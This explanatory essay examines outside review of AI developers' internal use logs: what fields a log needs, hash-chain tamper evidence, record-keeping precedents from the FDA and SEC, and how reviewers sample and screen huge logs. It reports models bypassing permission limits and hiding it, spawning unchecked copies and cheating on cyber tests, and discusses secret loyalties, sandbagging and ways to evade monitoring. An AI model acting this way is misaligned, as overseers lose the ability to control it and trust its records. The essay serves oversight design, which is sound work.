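# Outside review of AI developers' internal use logs and the role of internal safety officers

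## Internal use of AI and the case for outside review

Internal use is a company's use of an AI model that it developed, whether or not it also releases the model. Staff at companies that develop advanced AI use their models to write software, analyse experiments and generate training data for the next model, often weeks or months before any customer has access. Because this work happens on the company's own computers, the company usually holds the only full record of it. Researchers and legislators have proposed that people outside the company should be able to examine that record, and that someone inside should have enough independence to investigate and report what they find.

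Definitions of internal use differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, counts only systems available "exclusively" to the developer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models that staff run with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader definition is more useful, because a public model that runs inside the company without its safety filters and with access to the training cluster raises much the same concerns as a secret one.

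### The example of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff a first version of the model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it publicly six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, it offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and test results, reports that the company also restricted the model before staff got access. For the first time, Anthropic withheld a model from internal tools that would let it act on company systems, and spent 24 hours testing whether it might work against the company. The tests comprised about a dozen exercises, including a replay of a week of real internal coding requests. The testers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leadership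 lifted the block.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model, and acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning kinds of behaviour. Monitoring of staff's actual work with the model caught these later. This is a good reason to keep records of internal use, and it shows that an outsider who looked only at the tests would have missed the worst behaviour. The company's February 2026 risk report did not fill this gap because it did not apply to Mythos Preview, as the evaluation nonprofit METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

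Six weeks is not long by industry standards. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Some models are never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic staff were making heavy use of a model that the company had no plans to release. The model was stronger than Anthropic's best public one at the time, and staff used it for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks that it carried out on its own.

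Internal use differs from public use in more than length of time. The internal model is usually stronger, and staff may also run "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. The model also works close to the company's code base, training systems, security controls and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run elsewhere). After a public launch, customers, independent testers and journalists may notice faults, but few outsiders see internal use. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public use to widen as models speed up AI research, because a company gains less from selling a tool that would help its competitors catch up.

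### What review is meant to catch

An employee or contractor could misuse a model by stealing its weights, using an unfiltered version to plan an attack, or tampering with the training of the next model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises a mild case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

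The AI can also cause harm without anyone asking it to. Delaney and colleagues list sabotage of safety research, interference with the training of later models and the copying of weights to outside computers. The incidents developers have recorded so far are less dramatic. In the Anthropic incidents, early versions of Mythos Preview worked around limits on their permissions to finish a task, and in rare cases (fewer than one in 100,000 interactions) then hid what they had done. The company judged these to be reckless attempts to do the assigned work, with no separate hidden aim.

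Monitoring was also incomplete. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* a case from Anthropic's August report, in which an employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave a model an open-ended task near very sensitive resources. The model started more copies with their permission checks switched off. Staff found out because the model deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic conceded in the report that its monitoring still did not cover all employees. By the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

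The remaining danger is that the people who run the company misuse the model. There are no incident reports of this, so the concern rests on an argument about what very capable AI would make possible. That argument is the most directly relevant to who should do the reviewing.

### Why leaders are the hard case

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. According to the paper, rulers and executives have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse an order, and engineers can resign or talk to a journalist, but AI that replaces them removes this check. The argument assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond what existed when the paper appeared.

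Such systems might openly obey one leader, or they might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve their users while working for someone else. A chief executive could order a workforce of obedient AI systems to build that loyalty into the next model, which could then pass it on to its successors and eventually to military systems.

Exclusive access is the route that matters most for internal use. As models grow more dangerous, a company has good reason to let fewer employees use them at full strength. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the chief executive may escape this restriction by demanding unrestricted and unmonitored access on the grounds that it saves time or reduces legal liability. Once AI can do the research, the company also no longer needs many human researchers with access. A few people could end up with far stronger capabilities than anyone else knows about, particularly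 if they instruct the model to underperform on tests.

A purely internal check is weak against leaders who want to use their company's AI to seize political power. The staff who read the logs answer to managers, who answer to the chief executive, and someone in that chain can exempt an account from logging, rewrite the rule or dismiss the person asking questions. An internal monitoring team may be excellent at catching a contractor with a stolen key, but it is poorly placed to investigate whoever sets its budget. The same problem arises, less dramatically, when leaders only want to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

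A leader plotting a coup probably would not type the plan into a logged system, but a reviewer can look for other warning signs. An account with no records would be worth asking about, and so would a large block of computing power with no stated purpose, provided the reviewer has a separate measure of how much computing the company used. A harder problem is that misuse can look like ordinary work. Davidson and colleagues note that some steps towards a coup resemble legal lobbying, and that finding software flaws to exploit them looks like finding flaws to fix them. They recommend reviewing patterns across many sessions, together with the user's role and duties.

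They also admit that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. They reply that other powerful parties can resist some of these removals, and that many people who would take power if given the opportunity would not work hard to create one. This seems a fair defence of partial measures, though it largely fails to address the most determined leaders.

### Readers outside, officers inside

One of two remedies is to let outside reviewers read the internal use log, the stored record of who or what ran a model inside the developer, with which permissions, on what task and with what result. An outside reviewer is any person or body that the developer does not control, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court, an auditor or an invited investigator. In an audit, reviewers compare records with a stated standard and reach a finding, for example on whether the company followed its own access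 rules last quarter. In an inspection, they use a right of access to examine systems and records directly, and may pursue matters that no standard covers.

The other remedy is an insider with protected independence. A safety officer is a senior employee responsible for seeing that the developer's safety rules are followed. An inspector general, a role familiar from government, investigates the organisation from within but has legal protection and a duty to report to someone outside it. The two differ largely in their reporting line, meaning whom they answer to and who can appoint, pay or dismiss them. A safety officer whom the chief executive can fire at will has little independence.

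Outside reviewers need the help of an internal safety officer because logs contain only what someone chose to record. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people working through its human feedback platforms. The flag also kept those exchanges out of every review system. Raw transcripts survived, and when Anthropic later searched them, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But an outside reviewer who received only the review system's records would not have discovered that the filters were off. The reviewer would have needed to learn about the flag from someone who knew it existed, and an officer who attends engineering meetings and hears complaints is much more likely to know that than a visitor.

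If an internal safety officer finds wrongdoing by the developer's leaders and has no one outside the company to tell, the officer can only report it to the people responsible. A right to inform a legislature or regulator gives the officer an alternative, but whoever receives the report must be able to check it against the developer's records.

A letter of 2 September 2026 from the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) to Anthropic's chief executive shows what happens without such a right. Casar had asked about three incidents in which models undergoing security tests broke into real outside systems. The earliest had gone undetected for about three months. The company answered some questions but did not release the logs or say how often internally used models had acted outside their permitted environment. It assured him that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Casar may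 have been unfair about the company's motives, but he was right to reply that nobody outside could evaluate this assurance without the logs.

Some proposals already combine the two remedies. Stix and colleagues propose that each developer set up a technical team and an oversight board for internal use, and share information about capabilities and safety measures with government agencies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the authority to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. As of the August report, the trust had not requested a review.

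### The case against

An internal use log is partly a record of the company's research, so a competitor who read it would learn which experiments worked and, perhaps more usefully, which failed. Davidson and colleagues accept intellectual property as a reason to withhold some material from the public. They would show it to a limited set of trusted readers, publish a redacted version, and give auditors enough access to check the redactions. The auditors' check matters because a developer can redact too much. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic had one of its own models review the August risk report, the model criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. It suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account, and Anthropic called its criticisms fair. Trade secrets justify limits on who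 reads the log and what they may repeat, but they don't justify withholding it from all outside readers.

Security is a more awkward objection because the log may contain dangerous information, such as unpatched software flaws or biological results, and each extra copy could be stolen. Descriptions of a company's defences against its own staff are sensitive too. Delaney and colleagues warn that publishing them could help a malicious insider get around those defences, and recommend a confidential annex for regulators. Inspecting the log on the company's premises would avoid some of the copying, but it would make the reviewers depend on the company.

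Employees have their own interest in how logs are used, because a complete log preserves the half-formed ideas, complaints and personal matters they type into AI tools. Managers could even use the log to find whistleblowers, for example by searching for the engineer who asked a model how to report a safety concern, which would work against the purpose of review. Rules for outside access must therefore also cover access by the company's own leaders.

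Oversight also takes money and time. Davidson and colleagues concede that many of the security measures they favour could slow work or create legal risk, and they expect a leader to find burdensome rules easier to scrap. A former OpenAI employee, writing in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, asks for a fairly modest minimum in which companies log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up what looks wrong. This analysis need not delay anyone's work, but it cannot stop an action in progress. Reporting laws in California and New York already require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but the companies write those descriptions themselves.

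The most serious objection is that outside review, though meant to restrain developers, could give government officials more power. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state and military officials alongside company executives as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Officials with continuing access to a developer's log would learn what its strongest models can do and who works on them. They could use that knowledge to pressure the company or its staff, or to demand the same capabilities for themselves on national security grounds.

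They propose spreading the information among employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and independent expert bodies, so that no single reader has it alone. This strengthens the security objection, since every additional reader could leak it. No arrangement minimises both risks. Still, reading a log gives an official less power than running the model, and the law can separate the two. It can also require a log of the reviewers' searches and give a different body the right to inspect it.

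## What an internal use log records and how it is protected

AI developers have no common format for an internal use log. Several groups have drafted formats for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes compulsory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action and its outcome. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one is not binding. The EU's AI Act will require systems to record events automatically only if it classes them as high-risk, and not before December 2027.

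A developer's records also tend to be spread across several systems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists separate monitoring for its coding agent, proposed code changes and security. A reviewer may have to combine records to get an entry like the one below.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and the agent edits a settings file and restarts the run. A full entry might look like this.

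| Field | Example | Question a reviewer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| User or agent identity | Engineer 207, through agent 31 | Who started this, and through which chain of agents? |
| Role | Training infrastructure | Does the task fit the person's job? |
| Model version | Unreleased model, with a fingerprint of its weights | Which model ran, and had anyone modified it? |
| Safeguards | Cyber filter on, biology filter off | Could the model have helped with something dangerous? |
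| Prompt | "Find out why run 88 keeps crashing and fix it" | What did the user ask for? |
| Output | A summary of the repair | What did the model tell the user? |
| Reasoning text | The model's working notes | Did it consider getting around a restriction? |
| Tools called | Edited one named file, restarted run 88 | What did the agent actually do? |
| Computing power | 340 hours on one AI chip | Is this a plausible amount for the task? |
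| Approvals | Engineer 112 approved the restart of run 88 | Did someone with authority agree to this exact action? |
| Time | Start and end of each step | Did the approval come before the action? |

It is hard to record who is behind an agent's actions because agents start other agents. According to a draft architecture at the IETF, existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently recording who delegated the work, what the user intended or how permissions changed. In the Anthropic case where a model started copies of itself with permission checks turned off, a reviewer would need to trace every copy back to one employee's open-ended request.

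The safeguards field has to come from a part of the system that keeps running when the safeguards are off. Anthropic's contractor platforms did not meet this requirement. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many staff can use models with reduced filters. With reliable identity and safeguards fields, a reviewer could check that figure against the number of people who used those models.

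The list of tools matters more than the output, which is only the model's own account of its work, and the list needs to be detailed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft standard requires a log to include the action an agent requested but not particulars such as the recipient of an email. Without the recipient, a record that an agent sent an email is of little use to someone investigating a leak.

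Zhao's constructed example of an approval that looks legitimate shows why that field needs care too. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after the user clicks "confirm" in the chat window, and the mail system records the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has none on file for that email. The click shows that the chat software registered a confirmation under the user's account, but not that anyone authorised sending this attachment to this recipient. Three seconds before the agent sent another email, the permission server recorded an approval naming that email's recipient and document. A reviewer can rely on that approval because the agent did not write its record. One such approval can cover a batch of documents, so people don't face hundreds of requests that they click through without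 reading.

The fields for time and computing power are more useful when combined across many entries. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, ask developers to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models and whether agents typically run for minutes, hours or days without human steering. A reviewer could calculate both from a complete log. However, the log must record times as events happen. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late if nobody kept records during the work.

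### How a chain of fingerprints exposes changes

A log is tamper-evident if later changes or deletions can be detected. The usual method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The logging system calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

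h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so the latest depends on every entry so far. Once a day, the company gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider such as a regulator or auditor.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each entry is a number of chip-hours. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the new entry and 37 times the previous fingerprint. The chain starts from an agreed value of 500. After the third entry, the company files the latest fingerprint, 585, with the outsider. An administrator then changes the second entry from 900 chip-hours to 90.

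| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Altered record | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 540 | 40 | 540 |
| 2 | 900 | 880 | 90 | 070 |
| 3 | 25 | 585 | 25 | 615 |

If the administrator changes only the record, a reviewer who repeats the sums finds that entry 2 should have the fingerprint 070, while the log still shows 880. If the administrator also recalculates every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards, the log is consistent, but it ends in 615, and the outsider holds 585. *aiAuthZ* (July 2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also depends on an outside copy. It acknowledges that someone with enough privileges could rewrite the entire log, and that only an external copy would expose this.

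The toy is easy to cheat because the administrator can get back to 585 by also changing entry 3 to 995 hours. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 binary digits long, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a substitute text with the same fingerprint.

The outsider receives one short string a day and cannot read the log from it, so this part of the arrangement reveals almost none of the company's trade secrets. The administrator can still rewrite a day's entries before lodging that night's fingerprint, which leaves a gap of up to a day. Lodging fingerprints more often narrows the gap. The outsider should also ask why if a fingerprint does not arrive.

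These techniques are not new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked fingerprints to the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used them to time-stamp documents. Later designs arranged the fingerprints in a tree instead of a single line, which lets a company prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying about 20 fingerprints, without handing over the other entries. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses this method across the internet. AI developers mainly lack an outsider to hold the fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that if a log stays under its operator's control, everyone else still has to trust the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) would store the fingerprints on a blockchain, but a regulator's filing system would work just as well.

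### Records that are missing or false from the start

The chain protects an entry only after it is written, so it does not prevent the writer from recording something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the software that runs coding agents, which passes messages between the model and the computer and also writes the record of the run. They added a fingerprint chain to one such program and then made it falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. The team also examined 16 such programs and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program.

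Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, or sent one with an invalid detail, SWE-agent rejected the message and saved neither the message nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each record looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second source when checking whether records have been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One AI reader noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. Another noticed 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, noticed 37%.

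Checking the record against a second one worked much better. The team's test environment kept its own ledger of the messages passing between the model and the software. Comparing the two showed what had been left out of the record and what had been invented. In a trial whose rules the team set in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

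Zhao proves a similar conclusion. If an agent takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of its log, the log and all its fingerprints are the same as if the agent had never taken the action. No method of reading the log can distinguish the two cases, so an auditor who has only the developer's log cannot certify that the agent obeyed its policy or that the company kept its rules. A single well-documented breach can still prove that they did not.

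The second record must also be outside the control of whoever is under review. A record kept by another team in the company may be enough to check a contractor or an agent, but not the chief executive, who controls both teams. The best existing outside check is probably a cloud company's bill, which shows how much computing the developer rented but not how the developer used it. This check will weaken as developers build their own data centres, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company is doing.

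### Who and what the log misses

Whoever runs the log can often switch it off or exempt an account. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that there were simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, and described them only in the unredacted version.

One defence is separation of duties, which means dividing the work so that nobody can both do something and hide it. For instance, the engineers who run models cannot edit the log, and the log's administrators cannot run unfiltered models. Another is two-person approval, where the system refuses a sensitive action until a second authorised person agrees to it. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends dividing model development among different teams and suggests requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards. It acknowledges that two people might conspire, but a likelier weakness is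 that the approver works for the person asking, so the approver should have a different reporting line. Any decision to stop logging an account should also be logged before it takes effect.

Privately modified copies are a harder problem. Researchers constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further to change their behaviour), and any such run could remove the safeguards. The copy may then run under a name no reviewer recognises. Davidson and colleagues suggest logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing each new copy, though they note that the fine-tuning could be designed to fool the test. Recording a fingerprint of the weights with every use would help, because an unregistered copy would have an unfamiliar fingerprint. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching cryptographic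 signatures to all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that models read and write. The signatures have so far revealed one harmless fault.

A person who runs a model on a local machine may leave no entry in the central log. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covers full conversations, including the model's reasoning and tool use, and IT Brief UK reports that it misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. That is impressive coverage of ordinary work, but it is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because anyone with something to hide would try to use a setup the monitor doesn't cover. Davidson and colleagues suggest extending logs to researchers' own machines, which would be intrusive but would remove the most obvious way to avoid being logged.

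The reasoning field may become less informative even where coverage is complete. Models can work through part of a problem without writing it down, and the reasoning they do write may not be what drove their actions. Training can make this worse if developers reward or penalise the written reasoning, because a model may learn to write acceptable notes without changing its behaviour. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained models, including Mythos Preview, in this way at least twice, and that the company was unsure how much this had affected the final model's reasoning. After interviewing 25 experts and reviewing the research, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them. It is therefore sensible to rely on the log's record of actions and treat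 the reasoning text as a useful extra.

### How long to keep it

Deletion schedules can undo these protections by removing records before anyone knows to search them. If Anthropic had deleted its contractor transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost roughly the first eight of the eleven months without filters before it searched them. A developer should keep its log for considerably longer than it usually takes to discover a problem, which on this evidence means years rather than weeks.

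Zhao gives an example of how a gap in the records affects an investigation. An agent's entry for one email lacks its reference number, and the firm has lost the permission server's records for that hour while moving data between storage systems. The auditor cannot conclude that the email broke the rules, because it may have been approved. Zhao would record the verdict as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing.

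Employees' privacy is a good reason to delete some of the text. *aiAuthZ* offers a compromise in which the system encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and calculates the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry recording the erasure. A reviewer can still verify the chain and see that an action took place, what the system decided about it and when the text was erased, but can no longer read the text.

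Anthropic has been reconsidering its own schedule. It finished an internal study of data retention in March 2026 and decided in May not to set a public goal with a deadline, although it said it was undertaking a major project to improve retention for certain future models.

### Why a company might prefer not to log

Davidson and colleagues mention the risk that an opponent in a lawsuit could subpoena a developer's logs. Courts have already ordered OpenAI to produce customer chats in a copyright case. A detailed log could also be evidence that managers ignored a warning. A cautious lawyer might therefore reasonably advise the company to record less and delete logs sooner.

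However, developers also need logs to fix faults, investigate intruders and study how their models behave. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development. AI would search these records for signs of trouble from both staff and models. The legal risk is therefore unlikely to stop developers from keeping logs. It is more likely to affect which records they keep, and outside reviewers would most want the records that could embarrass senior people.

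Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. If the gap only leaves it unclear what happened, the company benefits from having lost the record. The law usually deals with this by making it an offence not to keep the record, whatever it would have shown. US regulators have done this for decades in drug manufacturing and securities trading.

### Record-keeping rules for drug makers and brokers

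21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 regulation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets the rules for drug makers' electronic records. The computer system must automatically record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. The manufacturer must keep this audit trail for as long as the record it belongs to and let FDA inspectors read and copy it. For drug batch records, that generally means at least a year after the batch expires. If a laboratory repeats a failed test until the batch passes, an inspector should be able to find the first result. FDA guidance from 2018 also recommends a form of separation of duties, in which the people who administer the system are independent of those responsible for the records' content.

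Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep their business communications for at least three years and some other records for six. For many years, a firm that stored these electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, it may instead keep an audit trail from which it can recreate any original that someone later changed. The older rule also required an outside party who could retrieve the records and give them to regulators if the firm would not. The 2022 amendments let a firm appoint one of its own senior executives for this, which is more convenient but less independent.

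The brokers' experience is more instructive for AI developers because their official archives were often in good order, but staff also discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal text messages, which the firms did not save. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for such failures. Senior supervisors who were supposed to prevent this had also used their personal phones for business, and the firm had often not searched those phones when it answered the SEC's subpoenas. By late 2024 the SEC had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms for similar failures, without having to prove that the missing messages concealed fraud.

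AI developers have no equivalent duty for most internal use. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the EU's AI Act does not require tamper-evident logs, even for the high-risk systems it covers. A rule modelled on the SEC's rule for brokers would apply to every run of a sufficiently capable model, wherever it took place, just as the SEC's rule covers business messages on any device. An engineer who moved a model to an unmonitored machine would put the company in breach, even if the work was harmless.

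## How reviewers search very large logs

A complete log is of little use if reviewers cannot find the relevant entries. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. At one minute per session, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to review 10 million sessions. Reviewers can instead read a random sample, search for entries that match a rule or a complaint, or have software screen every session and pass the suspicious ones to people.

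### Random sampling

In a simple random sample every session has the same chance of selection. If a fraction p of all sessions involves misuse and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single session is innocent. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n sampled sessions are innocent, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one is not.

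If misuse occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing a case. The chance that a sample of n sessions contains no misuse is (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate of misuse. For a 95% chance of including at least one case, that must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p sessions, or 300,000 here. At five minutes a session, one person would need more than 12 years to read them. The 300,000 figure assumes that the reader recognises every case. A reader who overlooks one case in ten would need about 333,000 sessions.

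A rate of one in 100,000 is realistic. Anthropic reported a lower rate for how often early versions of Claude Mythos Preview worked around a limit and then hid the workaround.

Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. A reviewer who checks 3,000 random sessions and finds a proper approval in every one can be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 lacks one. That is enough for many audit questions, such as whether staff generally follow the access rules. The reviewer should draw the sample personally, from a list whose total matches the number of entries in the tamper-evident chain. Otherwise the developer could leave sessions off the list.

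### Starting from a rule or a complaint

A complaint can greatly narrow the search. If it names an account and a two-week period, a reviewer may have only a few hundred sessions to read. An outside tip exposed the contractors who had misused an Anthropic access key. But complaints depend on someone noticing the misuse, so reviewers can also write rules that use the log's fields to select sessions automatically.

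The most obvious thing to check is the user's role. Reviewers should question a payroll clerk who asks a model to edit training data, but probably don't need to question a researcher who works on training data. Repetition also matters, because one refusal by a safety filter is often an accident, but forty in a week on the same subject, with the request reworded each time, look like an attempt to get past the filter. Reviewers can also concentrate on models with reduced safeguards, which relatively few people should be using.

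The role test works poorly for senior people, because a chief executive's job can justify almost any request. For them, missing records and approvals are better leads.

Hospitals already search their access logs by role, and one trial tested whether emailing the employees flagged by such a search reduced repeat violations. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, published in JAMA Network Open, studied a large academic medical centre in the first seven months of 2018. Its monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened a patient's record without permission and were not on the team treating that patient. On the night of the access, the hospital emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, to say that they had opened a record with no known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation.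 The other 225 received no email. Four of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the unwarned (40%).

Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, but the trial covered only one hospital. The hospital also disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the result does not show how well warnings work when combined with punishment. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Jiang and colleagues also call the trial nonrandomized but say they selected staff randomly, and their methods section includes a stray sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs.

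The kind of offence matters more for AI developers. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. This looks like curiosity about a particular person, which a warning email may well stop. An email seems less likely to stop someone stealing model weights, and it could teach a careful offender which rule to avoid triggering.

The hospital's rule worked because the hospital had a record of who was treating whom. A developer needs an equivalent record of who is assigned to which project. Reviews of FBI searches of intelligence databases similarly depend on whether the person had a proper work reason to look.

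### Screening every session

Reviewers use automated screening to cover the whole log, now often with a language model. Screening is difficult because misuse is rare.

If a log of 10 million sessions contains 100 misuses, a screening program that detects 90% of misuses and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes each, the alarms take about 1,700 hours to check, which is most of a working year for one person. A large developer can easily staff this work, but a small outside office may not be able to. Reviewers are also likely to start skimming after reading a hundred false alarms in a row.

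Reviewers can improve these odds with a more precise program or a narrower search. The last row of the table assumes that 50,000 of the sessions used models with reduced safeguards, and that half of the misuse took place in those sessions.

| Search | Sessions | Misuses present | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Whole log, with a tenth of the false alarm rate | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 | About 1,000 |
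| Models with reduced safeguards only | 50,000 | 50 | 45 | About 50 |

Almost half the alarms in the narrow search are real, and two people could check them all in a day, but the search cannot find the other 50 misuses. A sensible reviewer would read every alarm from the restricted models and only the most serious ones from everywhere else. Restricting the search also helps with sampling. Misuse occurs in one of every 1,000 sessions with the restricted models, so a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

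OpenAI's published figures suggest a much lower alarm rate than the example's. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in the five months, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. There are few enough alerts for people to review, but the count does not measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice.

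Reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions is also unlikely to reveal what the program missed unless the sample is very large. In the example, the program misses 10 cases in almost 10 million sessions, and a reviewer would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting known cases takes less work. If a reviewer secretly adds 100 staged misuses to the log and the program flags 90, the true detection rate for misuse of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The outside reviewer should write the staged cases, since a developer that wrote both the program and its test could make the test easy.

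The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did something similar when it looked for cheating by AI models in its own cybersecurity tests. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had found by hand. It still treats its counts as lower bounds. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran each of five models 475 times and that all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, so asking them was a poor substitute for searching the record.

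### Misuse spread over many sessions

A screening program that checks one session at a time will miss a project that someone has divided into small, ordinary requests. An engineer who wanted to give the next model a secret loyalty might need to make a hundred requests, each of which a colleague could have made for an innocent reason.

Sessions that are each very weak evidence of misuse can be strong evidence together. Suppose each session is 10% more likely to come from someone working on the forbidden project than from someone doing normal work. If the sessions were independent, a hundred of them would multiply the odds of misuse by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. The true figure is much lower because the sessions are not independent. An employee with an unusual but legitimate job produces a hundred unusual sessions for the same innocent reason. Reviewers should therefore respond to a high score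 by asking which approved project the work belongs to, rather than by accusing the employee.

Before combining sessions, the reviewer has to decide which ones belong together. Grouping by employee fails if an engineer borrows colleagues' accounts or works through agents that start other agents. Grouping by project or by the fingerprint of the model's weights may catch some of these cases, but a patient person who knows the grouping rules can still divide the work among more groups.

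Grouping conversations by subject has exposed misuse that no single conversation revealed. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that groups conversations by what users are asking for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them.

### Summaries that keep the text private

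Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio so that analysts could study customers' conversations without reading them. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar descriptions, and a second model gives each group a title and summary, again without private details. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. A final model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. The analyst sees a map of topics, from broad categories to narrow ones.

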